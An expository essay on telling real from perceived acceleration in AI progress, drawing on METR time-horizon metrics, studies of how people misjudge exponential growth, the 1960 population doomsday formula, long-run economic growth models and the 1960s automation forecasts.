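# Telling real acceleration from perceived acceleration when forecasting AI progress

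## What counts as acceleration, and why steady growth can feel like it

In technology and economics, acceleration means growth at a rising rate. People have claimed to see it for well over a century, in steam power, population and computing. Since the mid-2020s, these claims have centred on artificial intelligence (AI). People say AI systems are improving faster than they used to, and some forecasters expect them to improve faster still as they take over the work of building their successors. Forecasters who mistake steady growth for acceleration will expect large events too early, while those who miss a real acceleration will expect them too late. Much of the confusion comes from the word "faster", which can mean two different things.

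### Growth rates, breaks and jumps

A quantity can grow by a larger amount each year or by a larger percentage each year. The word "acceleration" is better reserved for the second case, because a rising percentage means that something has changed. If the percentage is constant, no new explanation is needed, since whatever has been driving the growth may simply be continuing.

The growth rate of a quantity $y$ is $g = \frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt}$, the yearly change divided by the current size. The doubling time is about $0.69/g$, so a quantity growing 7% a year doubles in roughly ten years. Growth accelerates when $g$ rises, which shortens the doubling time.

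A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 512 after nine years and 1,024 after ten. It gains 512 in the tenth year, more than the 511 it gained in the previous nine years combined. Every year's gain exceeds all the earlier gains combined, so anyone who watches the gains will keep feeling that the latest one dwarfs what came before, even though the growth rate stays at 100% a year. *Intuition and exponential growth* retells the legend built on this arithmetic, in which the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. The full board comes to more than 18 quintillion grains.

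Suppose instead that the doubling time shrinks, with the first doubling taking 24 months and each later one taking 20% less time than the one before. The tenth doubling is complete after about 107 months and the twentieth after about 119, and the formula reaches infinity at 120 months. This is hyperbolic growth, the kind of curve behind a 1960 forecast of infinite population. A series that kept its 24-month doubling time would have grown to only 32 times its starting value at 120 months. But the two series are hard to tell apart early on. The first doubling takes equally long in both, and the second arrives less than five months sooner in the accelerating series, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide.

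A logarithmic scale makes the difference easier to see. Equal heights on it stand for equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary scale, so the step from 1 to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 512 to 1,024, and the slope of the line is the growth rate. In the cases that follow, a trend break is a date after which a series follows a different slope, and a level shift is a one-off jump after which the old slope resumes.

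| Pattern | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts added each year | Straight line | Curve that flattens |
| Steady growth rate | Curve that keeps steepening | Straight line |
| Acceleration | Curve that steepens more sharply still | Curve that bends upwards |
| Trend break to a higher growth rate | Bend, easily lost in the curve | Kink, then a steeper straight line |
| Level shift upwards | Jump, then larger yearly gains than before | Jump, then a line parallel to the old one |

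A level shift, or one-time jump, can look like acceleration on a linear scale. Something that stands at 100 and grows 10% a year adds 10 in the next year. If a single invention lifts it to 200 overnight, it adds 20 in the next year, though its growth rate is still 10%. The jump equals about seven years of ordinary growth, and the series stays seven years ahead of its old schedule, whereas after a trend break, when the growth rate itself rises, the lead keeps widening. The research organisation Epoch AI allowed for both in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). One of the paper's curves consists of two separate lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The second line may start higher, climb more steeply, or do both.

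### The unit decides the shape

All of this assumes a quantity with a natural unit, such as tonnes of coal or dollars of output. AI capability has no natural unit, and the choice of unit can turn a straight line into a sharply accelerating curve.

The best-known example comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR gave AI systems software tasks that took human professionals anything from seconds to many hours, and computed each system's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. Plotted in minutes, the horizons shoot upwards. Plotted as the plain share of tasks solved, the same results lie close to a straight line until about 2024 and a steeper one afterwards. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that the curved picture and the straight one are essentially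 a single picture with a transformed vertical axis. His reason is in the formula. METR's method models the chance of success as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\alpha(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ the system's horizon, $\alpha$ a measure of how sharply success falls off with length, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The horizon enters as a logarithm. A fixed gain in score therefore goes with a fixed *multiple* of the horizon, and Lewis puts the exchange rate at about six points of score per doubling.

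In Lewis's most awkward example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that gain of 426 was larger than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in score, at Lewis's exchange rate, it was about eight points. This is the same problem as in the doubling series, except that it is no longer obvious which axis should be called "capability". Lewis thinks none should. One can defend minutes because people pay for work by the hour, and he grants that an economic reading of the horizon has some merit.

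A logarithmic chart can also mislead, because equal steps on it need not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using the data to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, it hardly rises at all. A jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look the same size on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise itself, but their result means that a burst of progress may partly reflect the range of task lengths the models were crossing.

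A further problem is that percentage growth is meaningless on an index that combines many benchmarks, because its scale has no true zero. Lewis notes that Epoch AI's index first put the model GPT-5 at 2.7 and now puts it at 150, purely because Epoch changed the scale. Progress on such an index can still accelerate, in the sense that models gain more points each year than the year before, but even that depends on the curve used to build the index. These indexes place models on a common scale by assuming, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does, that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability increases.

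Even with an agreed unit, a short series will fit several curves. METR fitted an exponential to its time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models in the data, the newest from November 2025, and the curve had already passed its turning point on 6 June 2025. The paper offered this as a sign of how fragile such forecasts are, and described continued exponential growth as also plausible. Absolute gains on an S-curve shrink after the turning point, but the measured gains grew, with a rise of 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. (Estimates at that end of the scale are very uncertain.) The flattening was therefore a poor forecast, but 15 points were too few to rule it out.

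### Why steady growth feels like acceleration

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a rising series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years and, at the same growth rate, reaches 22,026 five years later. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one of the 1975 tests, nine in ten participants gave less than half the correct answer and two thirds gave less than a tenth.

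Participants behaved as if they applied a constant growth factor that was far too low, using only about 0.20 of the true exponent when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw graphs. For the index above, the true factor is 2.72 a year. Someone who uses a fifth of the exponent multiplies by 1.22 instead and arrives at around 400. Seeing more data points doesn't help much either, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*.

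People also straighten exponential curves when they look back at the recent past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants estimated the number of COVID-19 cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March 2020. Their average estimates formed a nearly straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

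Together, these results imply that steady exponential growth will repeatedly surprise people. Someone who expects the index to grow by a factor of 1.22 sees it grow by 2.72, adjusts a little, and is wrong by a larger amount the next year. Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people attend more to the differences between successive numbers than to their ratios, and in exponential growth the differences keep rising. It is a short step to infer that people mistake steady growth for acceleration, though none of these experiments asked participants whether growth was *speeding up*. The same bias affects sceptics, because someone who imagines the curve as straighter than it is will dismiss a forecast that merely continues the existing trend.

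Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth does little to prevent the error. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), 83% of the people given daily growth rates believed that others would underestimate the number of cases, yet as a group they underestimated it too. Giving people doubling times instead of growth rates reduced the error. The evidence on logarithmic charts is more mixed. The 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) greatly underestimated growth on ordinary scales and were nearly accurate on logarithmic ones, but *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found that people overestimated growth on the logarithmic scale and misread such charts when they had to describe the data. *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022) tested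 521 people and found that mathematical knowledge helped. Participants extended straight lines accurately, which suggests that their difficulty was with exponential curves and not with extrapolation in general.

Memory probably adds to the effect, though the evidence is more indirect. People judge quantities by what comes to mind first. Timmers and Wagenaar cite an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people estimated the product of the numbers from 1 to 8 (40,320) much more accurately when the list began with 8. Recent changes come to mind first, and in more detail than old ones. The American historian Henry Adams made a related observation in *Chicago (1893)*, a chapter of his autobiography: "six months' oblivion amounts to newspaper-death". A list of great inventions drawn from memory will therefore cluster near the present even if inventions arrived at a steady pace.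 This is one difficulty with milestone charts like those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

News coverage can also make steady progress look like acceleration, because it reports events, and events can become more frequent while the underlying pace stays the same. Lewis imagines a laboratory with one very strong unreleased model. On a chart that rises one step for each new record, releasing the model all at once would appear as a single step after a quiet half-year, while splitting the same improvement into a hundred small releases would appear as an unprecedented burst. Epoch AI had a similar problem with real data, where more frequent releases mechanically look like faster progress, so it repeated its analysis with values filled in for the days between releases, a correction that newspaper readers don't have.

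### Henry Adams's law

Adams also made one of the earliest attempts to turn the feeling of acceleration into a law. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of the same autobiography that he dated 1904, he used coal output to measure how fast society was progressing. The world's coal output, counted as useful power, had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. In 1905, a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a ship with 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure for every ten years back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which he thought close enough.

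Adams called this doubling every ten years a "rate of acceleration". The term is defensible in mechanics, since each decade added more than the last, just as a comet falling towards the sun (his favourite image) covers more ground every hour. But doubling every ten years is growth of about 7% a year, and by his own account that rate had held for six decades, so his measured series is a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

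The bend in his curve came from the part he had not measured. For the eighteenth century he proposed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years and remarked that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted", which assumes the acceleration he needed to show. He then applied a uniform slower rate back to 1400 "to save trouble". As an alternative he offered a law of squares, in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. That would be true acceleration, but he chose the formula because it was simple and convenient. He was candid about all this and left the correction to statisticians. He was very likely right that power had grown more slowly before steam, but he had no sign that the growth rate was still rising in his own lifetime.

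Adams's personal evidence is odd in the same way, because it comes from the very start of the period over which he felt the world speeding up. He was born in 1838 and wrote that before he was six he had seen four impossibilities come true: the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early form of photograph.

Adams recalled that scientists around 1850 assumed such growth could not last, and that people who were elderly in the 1840s died believing in a coming "stationary period". They were wrong for at least half a century. Adams then erred in the other direction by expecting every American alive in 2000 to control unlimited power. Ten more doublings would have multiplied the power of 1900 by 1,024. World energy use grew enormously in the twentieth century, but nowhere near a thousandfold. Adams himself moved from a theory of smooth acceleration to one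 of sudden breaks. Hatch's *History, Science, and Metaphor* describes this scheme, in which history passes through five phases and each change of phase is radical and sudden.

Four questions sort out a case like this one, and they apply equally to the claims that came after it:

1. What did people claim, in what unit and over what period?
2. What did anyone measure, as opposed to assume?
3. Why did the impression arise?
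4. What could a careful observer have known at the time?

The last question guards against hindsight. Nobody in 1904 could have known when the doubling of coal power would end, but Adams's own figures already showed that the doubling had not been speeding up since 1840.

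## The 1960 forecast that population would become infinite in 2026

Henry Adams's coal figures grew at a steady rate, and only his guesses about earlier centuries made the growth appear to accelerate. World population is a better example of acceleration. Its growth rate had been rising for centuries by 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They wrote that population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

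The choice of 13 November was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The forecast had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and von Foerster and his coauthors did not expect the population to become infinite. But they meant the formula seriously, and it stayed fairly close to the real population for more than thirty years.

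### The formula

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply quickly at first, then compete for food, and their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people differ from flies because they communicate. People can band together against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. The three therefore let the growth rate *rise* with the size of the population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was

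$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $N$ is the number of people and $t$ the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula amounts to 179 billion divided by the number of years left until doomsday. The historical estimates strayed from the curve by about 7% on average, which is impressive for three adjustable numbers and two millennia.

To see why such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, suppose that the growth rate is proportional to some power $b$ of the population:

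$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^{b}.$$

If $b = 0$, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If $b = 1$, a population twice as large grows at twice the rate. Collecting the $N$ terms on one side gives

$$N^{-(1+b)}\,dN = a\,dt,$$

and integrating from a starting year $t_1$, when the population is $N_1$, gives

$$\frac{1}{b}\left(N_1^{-b} - N^{-b}\right) = a\,(t - t_1).$$

The right-hand side keeps growing as time passes. The left-hand side cannot, if $b$ is above zero. As $N$ grows, $N^{-b}$ shrinks towards zero, so the left-hand side can never exceed $N_1^{-b}/b$. It reaches that ceiling only when $N$ is infinite, which happens at

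$$t_0 = t_1 + \frac{1}{a\,b\,N_1^{b}} = t_1 + \frac{1}{b\,g_1},$$

where $g_1$ is the growth rate in the starting year. The time left is one divided by $b$ times the current growth rate. In the 1960 formula, $b$ is about 1.01 and the growth rate for 1960 is 1.48%, which leaves 67 years.

The doubling times shrink faster than in the earlier 120-month example. Each is about half as long as the last: 34 years from 1960, then 17, then 8. With any positive $b$, population becomes infinite at a finite date, and a smaller $b$ only delays that date. The same point came up again in the later argument about economic output.

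### The forecast and the head count

The table sets the formula's values beside United Nations estimates of the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.3 | about 270% |

The date forecast for infinite population passed last month. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses UN projections, puts the population at 8.30 billion in July 2026 and growth for the year at 0.83%. Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026) puts the peak growth rate at just over 2% in 1963, so the acceleration ended about three years after von Foerster and his colleagues published their forecast.

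Writers disagree about when the formula failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it started to become less accurate only around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates it to a few years after 1960.

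The dates differ because some of these writers look at the size of the population and others at its growth rate. In 1963 the formula's growth rate was about 1.6%, so the real population, growing at over 2%, pulled ahead of it. The formula's rate passed 2% in 1977, when the real rate had been falling for more than a decade. But the real population stayed above the formula's figure until the early 1990s, so anyone who checked only population size would have thought the formula was still holding for about fifteen years after the growth rates crossed.

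A careful reader in 1960 could have found a clue in the paper that the formula might not hold in the future. The paper extended the curve backwards and found that the first human would have lived about 200 billion years ago, when even the generous estimate it cited for the age of the universe was 24 billion years. It attributed this to its assumption about communication, which loses its meaning in the remote past. So the formula could fit two thousand years of data well and still fail outside that period, once its assumptions stopped holding. The margin of five and a half years does not reflect this risk, because it measures how precisely the data fix the date if the formula goes on holding.

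### Why population accelerated, and why it stopped

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of the acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea without using it up. Better ideas, such as new ways of growing wheat, let people produce more food. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so more food meant more people, who then had more ideas.

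This loop produces the 1960 curve. If each person is equally likely to come up with something useful, technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. If the population grows in step with technology, the population's growth rate is also proportional to its size, which is the case $b = 1$.

Kremer had a second test that didn't require a continuous series of ancient data. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If people are the source of ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived, and they roughly had. The people of Flinders Island had died out. But five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in much besides size, including the plants and animals available for farming.

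The loop broke when more food stopped leading to more people. In the demographic transition, medicine, sanitation and better food lower death rates first, and population surges until birth rates fall too. This lag explains why the real growth rate in the 1960s exceeded even the doomsday formula's, and it means the final acceleration was partly temporary. After birth rates fell, technology kept improving, but the gains went into higher living standards instead of larger families.

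In Gibbs's article, Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is fair, except that the 1960 paper did identify family size as the right variable. It ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold families to just over two children, and said that building one would be extraordinarily difficult. It did not predict that family size would fall so far without one.

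Average fertility is now close to their target. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated it at about 2.2 children per woman or lower worldwide, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026). That may already be too few to replace the current generation. Neither the economists' projection nor the United Nations' (2024) includes accelerating population growth. The economists expect population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, and the United Nations expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

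### From population to world output

The end of the population boom did not settle whether the *economy* would go on accelerating. For most of history, population was a fair measure of what humanity could do, but in the last century or two wealth has grown much faster than population. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) therefore uses world output instead, with a series that goes back two million years.

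Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed that growth had sped up in a few large steps, with a steady rate in between. In his preferred version, which has three "growth modes", output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years under industry. The actual doubling time was about 15 years when he wrote, which he explained by the slow changeover from farming to industry. The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

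The comparison is biased toward the steps, since a model with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better. Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold in the following century. A four-mode version predicted 35-fold growth, but the three-mode version he preferred predicted only 22-fold, because it put the changeover to industry about forty years too late.

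He then estimated that another step of the same kind would produce an economy that doubles every one to three weeks, probably beginning within the next century. This is very little evidence to go on, because the estimate rests on three past jumps in the growth rate, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human output. Still, his model shows that past growth can suggest a future explosion even if it was never hyperbolic.

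David Roodman returned to the smooth curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He was then working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. His equation has the same form as the one above, but adds random shocks at every moment to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. A shock can change the later course of a simulated history, and in one run the economy exploded before 3000 BC.

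Starting from 2019, Roodman's fitted model made an explosion practically certain, although he had hoped that randomness would make infinity avoidable. The median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Like the margin of error in 1960, this range holds only if the equation is correct, which Roodman acknowledges in a note.

The model also fit some periods worse than others. Roodman repeatedly gave it only the data up to a certain date, simulated what might come next and compared the simulations with actual output. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were unusually low. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century and slower in recent decades than a smooth acceleration would produce.

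Roodman puts $b$ at about 0.55 for world output. By a rough calculation that ignores the random shocks, an economy with that exponent and 28 years to go until infinity should be growing by about 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. For output to become infinite in 2047, growth would have to catch up with a curve it had already fallen well below.

Roodman did not believe in infinite output either. He took the explosion as a sign that the equation stops working somewhere. When he added natural resources that growth could use up, the simulated boom turned into a collapse. But he thought the tendency to accelerate had a sound basis in economics. He illustrated it with an economy that has one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit a year. If it doubles all four, output quadruples, because there are twice as many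 inputs and each is twice as productive. Reinvesting that larger output at the same rate raises every input from 2 units to 6, and output then grows ninefold.

Standard models avoid this spiral by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the economy. Roodman found that assumption implausible, since richer societies spend more on research. The weak point of his example lies elsewhere, in the workers, who multiply along with everything else. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the demographic transition to explain why the long acceleration gave way to steady growth, and notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. (Economic models of explosive growth from AI put machines in the place of the missing workers.)

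### How good are the ancient numbers?

All of these curves depend on figures for periods when hardly anyone counted populations. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He accepted that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend and thought a one-off change fit the evidence at least as well. When he estimated $b$ from the population figures up to 1700, he got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes both steady exponential growth and considerable acceleration. He says the data are too poor for this result to mean much either way.

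The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Garfinkel, conceded much of this but still thought continuous acceleration was the better guess. One of his calculations shows how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the population estimate for AD 1. By the usual estimates, population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years as well, it would have multiplied 13,000 times. With some 200 million people alive in AD 1, that would leave only about 15,000 in 10,000 BC, whereas Roodman's series has 4 million. On these figures, growth must have been slower before AD 1 and accelerated afterward. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives hundredfold growth over the earlier 10,000 years. That is quite believable, and the evidence for acceleration before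 1500 mostly disappears.

Christiano argued that a few separate exponentials need more parameters than one smooth curve and are a poor fit to the data since 1500, which are better than the earlier data. Garfinkel replied that he would not expect a transition between two kinds of economy to look like a tidy sum of exponentials. He also pointed out that the arrival of crops from the Americas, especially potatoes and maize, probably caused much of the population growth after 1500, and that a one-off event like this is weak evidence about any long-run law.

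Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong thing. Kremer's theory has $b = 1$, but any $b$ above zero still leads to infinity, so rejecting $b = 1$ does not reject the explosion. Roodman is right about this, given the derivation above. He also defended Kremer's statistics and complained that few people in the debate had said exactly what would count as a bad fit. But he partly conceded the main point, finding it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes and putting significant weight on all of those episodes being in the past.

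Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right. Growth rates clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but it is uncertain whether that rise was part of a pattern thousands of years old, and fitting a better curve can't replace the missing census data. Christiano claimed little more than this for the forecast. His answer to whether history implies another take-off was "maybe, maybe not", and he added that decades of slower growth had made stagnation more likely. He still thought the long record was a good reason to doubt that the future must resemble the recent past.

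## The 1960s claims about automation and the speed of change

World population growth peaked in 1963. In March 1964, a group of American academics, writers and activists told President Lyndon Johnson that another acceleration was beginning, in what machines could produce. Six years later, the writer Alvin Toffler claimed in a bestselling book that nearly all of social life was speeding up. Productivity was in fact growing faster than before the war, and new products were reaching the market sooner, but Toffler and the 1964 group extended these trends too far.

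### Machines, jobs and incomes

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, wrote of revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. Most of their memorandum was about cybernation. They argued that people can buy things mainly because they have jobs. If automated factories need ever fewer workers, the displaced workers buy less, and the fall in sales puts other people out of work. Output could become almost unlimited while a growing part of the population stayed poor. They concluded that automation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes, and called for an adequate income for everyone as a right.

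They offered three main pieces of evidence. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the postwar average, and they expected it to grow faster still. Unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% throughout the decade, and they thought that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count. They also credited private industry with creating, "through its own efforts", only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. They thought private employers would probably not create a significant number of jobs in the coming years.

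Three years is a very short period for measuring productivity growth, and these three followed a recession. Output per hour usually jumps in a recovery, because firms get more work out of the staff and machines they had kept idle during the slump. The unemployment figures were harder to dismiss, because unemployment had stalled at a higher level after each recession since the Korean War. Congress was worried enough to set up a commission that August.

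### What the commission found

The commission's members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the union leader Walter Reuther and, from 1965, Thomas Watson of the computer maker IBM. Their report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), used output per hour as its main measure of technological change, but noted that education and investment also affect output per hour. In the private economy, output per hour grew by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965, which shortened the doubling time from about 36 years to 22.

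Productivity growth had accelerated, but much of the increase came from farming, where output per hour was rising by 5.7% a year. Without agriculture, the growth rate had risen from 2% to 2.5%, less than half of the overall increase. The earlier period also included the Depression, which makes the contrast look sharper. The commission concluded that the pace of change had increased and might increase further, but that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred". Reuther and four other members, using the same figures, complained that the report lacked urgency, since the trend rate had gone up by more than half.

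On unemployment, the commission used some simple arithmetic. To keep the unemployment rate steady, output has to grow as fast as output per hour plus the labour force, minus any decline in working hours:

$$g_{\text{output}} = g_{\text{output per hour}} + g_{\text{labour force}} - (\text{yearly fall in hours}).$$

The commission expected productivity in the whole economy to grow by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours fell slowly, so output would have to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. Fast productivity growth therefore raises the amount of spending an economy needs, but it causes mass unemployment only if spending fails to keep up. Between 1953 and 1960 output had grown by just 2.4% a year, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points would have stopped unemployment from rising. It blamed weak demand, which governments could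 remedy.

After Congress cut taxes in early 1964, unemployment fell from 5.0% that August to 3.8% in February 1966, when the commission reported, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The workers who gained most were those the memorandum had described as unable to compete with machines. During 1965, unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, compared with a fall from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. If machines had made uneducated workers unemployable, higher spending should not have brought so many of them back into work.

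The memorandum's defenders could reply that its signatories had said military spending was propping up employment, and that by 1966 the Vietnam War was adding to demand. But unemployment had started falling before the main build-up. And if machines could supply almost unlimited output with little labour, as the memorandum claimed, military orders would not have created many jobs either.

The signatories were right that automation was hurting particular groups. American farm employment fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and coal mining lost 46% of its jobs in seven years. Many of the displaced farm workers were Black Americans who moved to cities where employers discriminated against them. The commission described all this at length and recommended a guaranteed minimum family income and public jobs for people who could not find other work. These proposals were fairly close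 to what the memorandum had asked for.

### After 1973

Productivity growth then slowed, which neither group had expected. The commission had thought a moderate acceleration possible in the longer run, and the memorandum's signatories had expected a rapid one. The postwar acceleration was real and lasted about a quarter of a century. In data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour outside farming grew roughly 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, but about 1.5% a year from 1973 until growth revived in the mid-1990s.

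Employment did not match the memorandum's predictions either. Private payrolls grew from about 49 million people in 1964 to about 63 million in 1973. Unemployment fell to 3.5% in 1969, then climbed to 8.5% in 1975, in a recession that followed the oil shock. That was the worst unemployment since the war, and it came as productivity growth was slowing. Runaway automation would have raised both together. The bureau had projected for the commission that 88.7 million people would be working in 1975 if unemployment was 3%. Despite the recession, the actual figure was about 86 million.

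The memorandum also pointed out that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and this worry has held up better. In the mid-1960s about 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work, and the share has since gradually fallen to about 89%. But so many women took jobs that the labour force as a whole grew faster than the population until about 2000.

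### *Future Shock* and the shrinking lag

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock*, published in 1970, extended the argument from factories to everyday life. It describes technology as a loop in which someone has an idea, someone else puts it to use, and its spread helps people come up with new ideas. If each step takes less time than before, the loop speeds up.

For the step from idea to use, Toffler relied on Frank Lynn's study of twenty major innovations, such as frozen food and antibiotics. Lynn had found that the average delay had fallen by more than 60% since the beginning of the century. He had done the study for the 1966 commission, whose report gives the details:

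| Period | Discovery to recognised commercial potential | Development into a product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
| 1920–1944 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–1964 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

Nearly all of the improvement came from people recognizing the value of a discovery sooner, while developing the product took almost as long as before. The sample is also small, with twenty innovations over three periods, or about seven in each. Consumer products took 20 years on average and industrial ones 34, so a later period with more consumer products would look faster even if nothing else had changed.

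In the commission's second study, Edwin Mansfield followed twelve innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency for newer ones to spread faster. Lynn found that innovations spread much faster in the interwar years than in the early twentieth century, but that the pace increased only slightly after 1945. The commission accepted that lags had shortened but warned that no small set of case studies could be conclusive.

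Toffler wrote that the pace of diffusion was rising "with astonishing speed". His evidence was a study of household appliances by Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute. Appliances introduced before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as the television and the electric frying pan, took eight years.

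This comparison has a serious flaw. An appliance that came out in 1959 could show a lag of at most eleven years when Toffler's book appeared, because any later peak hadn't happened yet. Products that would peak later were either left out of the newer group or recorded with too early a peak. The older appliances also came out when most American homes had no electricity, before a depression and a world war. The true lag may well have fallen, but these figures can't show by how much.

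Another of his figures fits steady growth just as well as acceleration. Toffler repeated the popular statistic that 90% of all the scientists who ever lived were alive at the time. He also gave a doubling time of about fifteen years for scientific journals and articles. Suppose the number of people entering science doubles every fifteen years too, and that each lives for another 50 years. The share of all scientists who are still alive is then

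$$1 - 2^{-50/15} \approx 0.90.$$

The figure would also have been 90% a century earlier, if science was already growing at that rate. Steady doubling produces the same figure in every generation, so it does not show that the present is unusual.

Toffler's economic forecast did require acceleration, and it failed within a few years. He wrote that output in the rich countries was doubling about every fifteen years and that the doubling times were shrinking. The United States was then growing by 4.5% a year. At that constant rate, American output would have grown elevenfold in 55 years, but it has actually grown between four- and fivefold. Toffler also described a chart of travel speeds on which progress over the past generation would "leap vertically off the page". Travel speeds stopped climbing steeply at about the same time as economic growth slowed, and airliners today fly about as fast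 as they did in 1970.

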